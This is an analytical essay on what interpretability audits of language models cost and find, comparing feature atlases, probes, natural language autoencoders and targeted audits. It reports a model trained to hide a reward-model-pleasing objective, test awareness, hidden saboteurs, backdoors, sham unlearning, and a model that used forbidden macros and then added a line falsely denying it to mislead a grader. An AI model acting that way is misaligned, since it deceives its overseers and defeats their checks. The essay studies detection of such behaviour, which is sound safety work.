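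Rules to slow AI development could free up many chips for safety teams. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give a hypothetical example in which capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing without such rules and 20% with them. With the rules, serving customers uses another 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, that 29% would cost $11.6 billion a year, slightly more than the high version of the reference case. Much of it would go to monitoring and other work, but the middle version would need only a very small share.

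### Who else might pay

A company that sells shares might find it harder to defend a project that brings in no revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh investors' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That gives its directors room to pay for safety work. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety.

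A government could require the spending instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety, with outside auditors checking how they use their chips. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish all code and outputs from that computing, with limited exceptions. A feature atlas built with the safety share would then become public, and its cost could be spread over many more users. The company would probably ask for an exception, since the dictionaries would reveal a good deal about a model it keeps secret.

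Governments could also pay for an atlas of an open model without needing anyone's permission. At the middle prices, labelling and testing both signs of every neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would cost a little over $1 million. A dictionary of 34 million features at each of its 40 layers would bring the cost to about $36 million, if 35% of the features were live. A public research agency could afford either. How much the atlas would help with closed frontier models depends on whether different models learn the same features.

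Goodfire's neuron atlas suggests that at least one private firm thinks some of this work is worth paying for. Such a firm could also supply the agents and software for a closed model if the developer cooperated.

Independent auditors are unlikely to have $142 million, but they could take over the human checks, which are among the cheapest parts of the bill and the part where it matters most that the company isn't checking its own work. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. Checking their own random sample of 300 labels at each of the 100 layers would take those evaluators 2,500 hours and cost about $125,000 at $50 an hour, or perhaps $500,000 if they needed specialists.

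## What targeted audits find and what they miss

The middle version of full coverage would cost about $142 million, which could instead pay for many targeted audits. Whether the audits would be a better purchase depends on how often they find what is wrong with a model and what kinds of problems they tend to miss.

### Finding a planted objective

The best-known test uses a Claude model that Anthropic misaligned on purpose. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained it to do whatever it believed a reward model (the automatic grader that scores answers during training) would score highly, and to conceal this. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly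 share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. To succeed, an auditor must find the motive that connects these habits, not just individual habits.

Teams of people played the game first, without knowing the objective. Some teams found it by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*). Anthropic later gave the game to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their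 findings raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four would be enough to include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the extra runs probably shared many of their mistakes, or the combining step could not always tell which run was right.

The early successes also depended on the dictionary's training data. Agents could win with a dictionary trained on the same text as the model, including the documents about the fictional study, but they failed when those documents were left out of the dictionary's training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first dictionary worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. That would be little help with a real problem whose cause is extremely rare in the data or spread over many documents that look harmless individually.

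### Turning activations into text

The same researchers built a tool that doesn't use a list of features at all. A natural language autoencoder has two halves. The first half, the verbalizer, takes a single activation and writes a description of it in ordinary prose, at most about 500 tokens long. The second half, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Both halves start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one in question. Training minimises the average of

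‖**h** − R(z)‖²

where **h** is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse code.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation. The loss doesn't require those descriptions to make sense to a person, and when the team started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So the team first trained both halves on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

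The two halves could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

The cost of this method depends on how many activations someone reads, not on how many features the model has. At Claude Fable 5.2's batch price for output, a 500-token description would cost about one cent, so $142 million would buy 14 billion of them. Training costs far less than an atlas. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about $1,150 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, it would be about $85,000 for a model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token, plus the cost of the first stage.

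One autoencoder may not be enough, because it covers a single layer. In the auditing game, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. But covering even ten layers would probably cost less than $1 million.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

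Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model started writing in it, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they then found such examples in the data.

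In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the auditors thought the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone.

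The largest study concerned test awareness. Anthropic used a "this is a test" direction on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in the second section. Computing this direction takes only two prompts, which cost about a tenth of a cent to run if each is 100 tokens long. But subtracting it helps only someone who already suspects test awareness, and doesn't show when the model is aware of being tested.

For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives test-aware rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for a popular coding benchmark, compared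 with less than 1% for real conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a test-awareness direction to the model's activations, fell when they subtracted it, and tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

However, the sampling missed a lot. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. If the suspicion shows up in only 20 tokens of a 5,000-token transcript, a random sample of 50 tokens has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Reading all 5,000 would cost about $50 per transcript.

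The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, they mentioned a chronicle that does not appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. False claims about the model's reasoning are not as easy to catch as false claims about the text, so the team treats the descriptions as leads and looks for other evidence.

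The team also returned to the auditing game with an autoencoder and a dictionary, both trained only on generic text. Agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time without seeing any of the model's training data, while agents without it found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These rates are low for a single run, but running an agent again is cheap.

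The dictionary did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but agents did not find a feature for the idea that connected them. This is probably the most direct evidence in the dispute, because someone could have labelled every feature in that dictionary perfectly and still not have found the connecting idea among the labels. A larger dictionary, or one trained on the right documents, might have included a feature for it.

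### When a simple probe is enough

The case for dictionaries is weakest when the auditor already knows what to look for, as Google DeepMind found when it compared them with ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They found that dictionaries gave no consistent advantage even in situations where they might be expected to help, such as when training examples were scarce or mislabelled.

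The equations in the first section suggest why. A feature's activity is ReLU(**e** · **x** + b), so flagging a text whenever the activity exceeds some threshold *t* is the same as flagging it whenever

**e** · **x** > *t* − b

That is a linear probe whose direction **e** comes from a dictionary. A probe trained for the task can use any direction, including **e**, so with enough labelled examples, the best probe can't do worse than the best single feature on similar texts. The feature could still do better when examples are few or new texts are very different, which is why the 2025 results were informative.

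A probe is also cheap. At the computing prices used earlier, running the model on 10,000 examples of 100 tokens would cost about $6. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, so a company could apply it to every token. The encoder of a 34-million-feature dictionary would add about 17% at each layer. A natural language autoencoder would multiply the cost by about 500, making it too expensive for the constant monitoring that Lindsey's team now wants to do.

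Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples or a dictionary. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A probe is the better choice for an auditor with labelled examples, but neurons could be useful at the start of an investigation, before there are any.

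Defenders of dictionaries reply that real audits often begin with no concept to probe for. In the case of the Russian answers, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool would have revealed that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. A leading question would also have given weaker evidence, because the tool could have produced a plausible answer from the question alone.

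This argument supports any method that works without a stated hypothesis, and dictionaries are no longer the only one. Dictionaries have some advantages over the newer tool. In the calculator case, the team confirmed its explanation by tracing how dictionary features affected the answer, which showed that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The team also suspects that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even if a more mechanical method could detect it. Work on dictionaries has continued for such reasons, and in June 2026 Anthropic published early results on a new kind, called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

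### Labelling only the features that matter to a prompt

An auditor who does want to use a dictionary can label just a small part of it. Chen and colleagues measured how much this saves in their paper *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, which also supplied one of the labelling prices in the fifth section. They studied Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B with public cross-layer transcoders, a related type of dictionary whose features can write to several later layers.

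One task uses sentences like "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which the model should continue with "Arthur". The method runs the model on the normal sentence and on an altered one. For each feature, it multiplies the change in activity between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the feature's output affects the answer. It keeps and labels only the highest-scoring features.

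An average prompt activates 4,188 features in the Llama model and 5,190 in the Gemma model, counting a feature once for each token it is active on. At $0.0235 each, labelling and testing all of them would cost $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma. Keeping only 100 would reduce the cost to $2.35, which is 42 times less for Llama and 52 times less for Gemma.

The saving is even larger across 2,000 prompts, because the same features keep coming up. For the Llama model, the method kept about 4,400 different features at a cost of $103, while the whole dictionary would cost $12,321, or 119 times as much. But the prompts differed mainly in names and objects. If each new question needed 4,400 features that no earlier question had used, 119 questions would cost as much as the full dictionary. For the 1.2 billion live features of the reference case, the same calculation gives about 270,000 questions. Frontier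 models would probably need more features per question, but even with a hundred times as many, the company would have to ask 2,700 unrelated questions before full labelling was cheaper.

The 100 features leave out a great deal of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues measure this with a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (*L*(kept features) − *L*(altered)) / (*L*(full model) − *L*(altered))

Here *L* is how strongly the model's output favors the right name over the wrong one. A score of 1 means the kept features fully account for this difference.

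| Features kept per prompt | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, Gemma | Cost per prompt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | $1.18 | 84 to 104 times |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 | $2.35 | 42 to 52 times |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 | $4.70 | 21 to 26 times |
| 800 | 0.76 | 0.90 | $18.80 | 5 to 6 times |

So at the advertised saving, the method explains only about a third of the behaviour, and explaining most of it reduces the saving to a factor of five or six. The method can also drop features that matter. Reducing the budget from 100 to 50, for example, removed a feature that responds to "and" between two names and helps establish the structure of the sentence.

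The auditor also needs the dictionary before pruning can begin. In the reference case, the dictionary would still cost $4 million to $23 million, although a targeted audit would avoid most of the $118 million that the middle version spends on labels, scores and causal tests. The auditor must still decide which behaviour to explain, because the method can show how a model chooses "Arthur" but not which behaviours deserve an explanation.

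The same limit applies to most of the cheap methods:

| Method | What the auditor needs first | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from two prompts | A concept | $0.001 |
| Probe | A concept and labelled examples | $6, plus the labels |
| Pruned dictionary, 100 features | A behaviour to measure | $2.35 per prompt, plus the dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder, 50 tokens | A transcript | $0.50 per transcript, plus training |
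| Reference case, middle version | Nothing | $142 million |

### Problems that nobody thought to plant

Supporters of full coverage can point out that nearly all the success rates for audits come from planted behaviours. Someone had to think of each behaviour, and the auditors knew there was probably something to find. An audit could catch every problem of this sort and still miss one that nobody had imagined.

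Planting more behaviours doesn't remove the difficulty. Anthropic's AuditBench has 56 models with hidden behaviours in 14 categories, but its designers chose the categories. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is a good result, but the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, and the paper claims only that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

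Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect inside a model. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusting the training so the versions showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with four techniques that read or steer activations.

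Success varied greatly with the training method, even among models that behaved almost the same. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training instead of adding it at the end, and generally much harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A real problem is more likely to arise during ordinary training than in a short extra session devoted to it, so audits would probably find real problems less often than published success rates suggest. However, the models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were simple, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

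Some of the problems in the previous examples arose without anyone planting them, including the Russian answers and the misreported calculation in Claude Opus 4.6. In training transcripts from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions revealed another such problem. The model had instructions not to use macros (a kind of coding shortcut), used one anyway, and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions characterized this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

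Still, all of these cases had a transcript in which something had gone wrong. An audit that starts from transcripts can't find a behaviour that has never appeared in one, such as a response to a trigger phrase that no tester has typed. The strongest remaining advantage of an atlas is that it might include a feature for that phrase. But the feature would look dead if the phrase was missing from the researchers' text.

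The auditing game also suggests that audits fail when auditors look in the wrong place. Agents that could search all the model's training data did worse than agents that could search only the earliest part, which contained the documents about the fictional study. The agents with full access assumed that misalignment must come from later training and mostly searched there. Although an atlas is built without such assumptions, the people or agents searching it would still have them.

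### Cheap labels for everything, or only for what changed

A company could give every feature a cheap label and save careful study for the suspicious ones. This is already happening with neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model of about the same size (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, October 2024). By November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* had announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from Neuronpedia users.

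In the reference case, labeling and scoring every live feature with the cheapest methods in the fifth section would cost $0.9 million. Having an agent investigate one feature in 10,000, at $3 each, would add $360,000. The dictionaries would add $23 million, bringing the total to about $24 million, a sixth of the middle version. Nearly all of that would go to finding the features. For the 8 million units in the neuron case, the labels would cost about $6,400, and the agent could investigate one unit in a hundred for $240,000.

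A targeted audit works only if the cheap labels make the right features look suspicious. The neuron described in the third section adds "John" to the output, but Shone and Dunlap point out that its automatic description, from Choi and colleagues' work, does not mention John. Feature labels can mislead in the same way, as they did for the two "green" features in the sixth section.

A dangerous mechanism would probably involve several features, and an auditor needs only one of them as a lead. If there are five and each has a 30% chance of getting a suspicious label, the chance that at least one does is 83%, assuming the labels fail independently. If the features look harmless separately and each has only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one suspicious label falls to about 10%. Using labels to choose which features to investigate could therefore work well for a feature about blackmail and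 badly for a mechanism made from ordinary knowledge of people and persuasion.

The other compromise is to compare two versions of a model and study only the differences. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tried this on models with backdoors, models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods used seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which an ordinary test of the model's answers could easily have missed.

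Comparing model versions could make repeated coverage much cheaper. Running two versions of the reference model and all their encoders over 10 million tokens would cost about $2,000. If a tenth of the live features had changed noticeably, labelling and testing only those at the middle prices would cost about $12 million, compared with $118 million for all live features.

But comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a problem that both share. In the auditing game, the model learned about the supposed preferences of reward models before it learned to act on them, so someone who compared only the versions before and after the second stage might see the new habits and miss the knowledge behind them. Even in Szablewski and colleagues' main tests, which compared each altered model with an earlier one, the more realistic quirks were often hard to find. A company could reasonably use comparison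 for routine updates, where most of the model has already been audited, but it would need another method for a model trained from scratch.

### An experiment at equal cost

Nobody has given an atlas team and a team of targeted auditors the same budget and the same models. A small test would not be very expensive, since labelling and testing the whole public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B costs about $10,000 at Chen and colleagues' prices. Suppose each team has $20,000 to audit 90 altered copies of the model. That is about enough copies to tell a 30% success rate from a 50% one. The atlas team would spend half its money on labels and have $111 left for each audit, compared with $222 for the targeted auditors. Repeating the test with more or fewer copies would show how many audits it takes for an atlas to pay for itself.

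The organisers should leave some copies unaltered, to count false alarms, and mix quirks into the ordinary training of others. They could also plant causes rather than behaviours, which would partly avoid having to imagine each behaviour. For example, they might mismatch questions and answers in the training data, or put a bug in the grader, without knowing what the model would learn. Claude Opus 4.6's language switching arose in much this way. After both teams had submitted their findings, the organisers would test the models at length to see what had gone wrong.

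A small model may not be capable of the behaviour that worries people most, so the experiment would have to continue on a frontier model. Before a release, the developer could seal the reports of an atlas team and a targeted team, then compare each report a year later with the problems that had come up in use. The overlap between the reports would also help estimate how many problems both teams had missed. If one team found 20 real problems, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams would have found 25, so they would have missed about five. This estimate assumes the teams' successes are independent, and it would be too low if some problems were hard for both methods to find.
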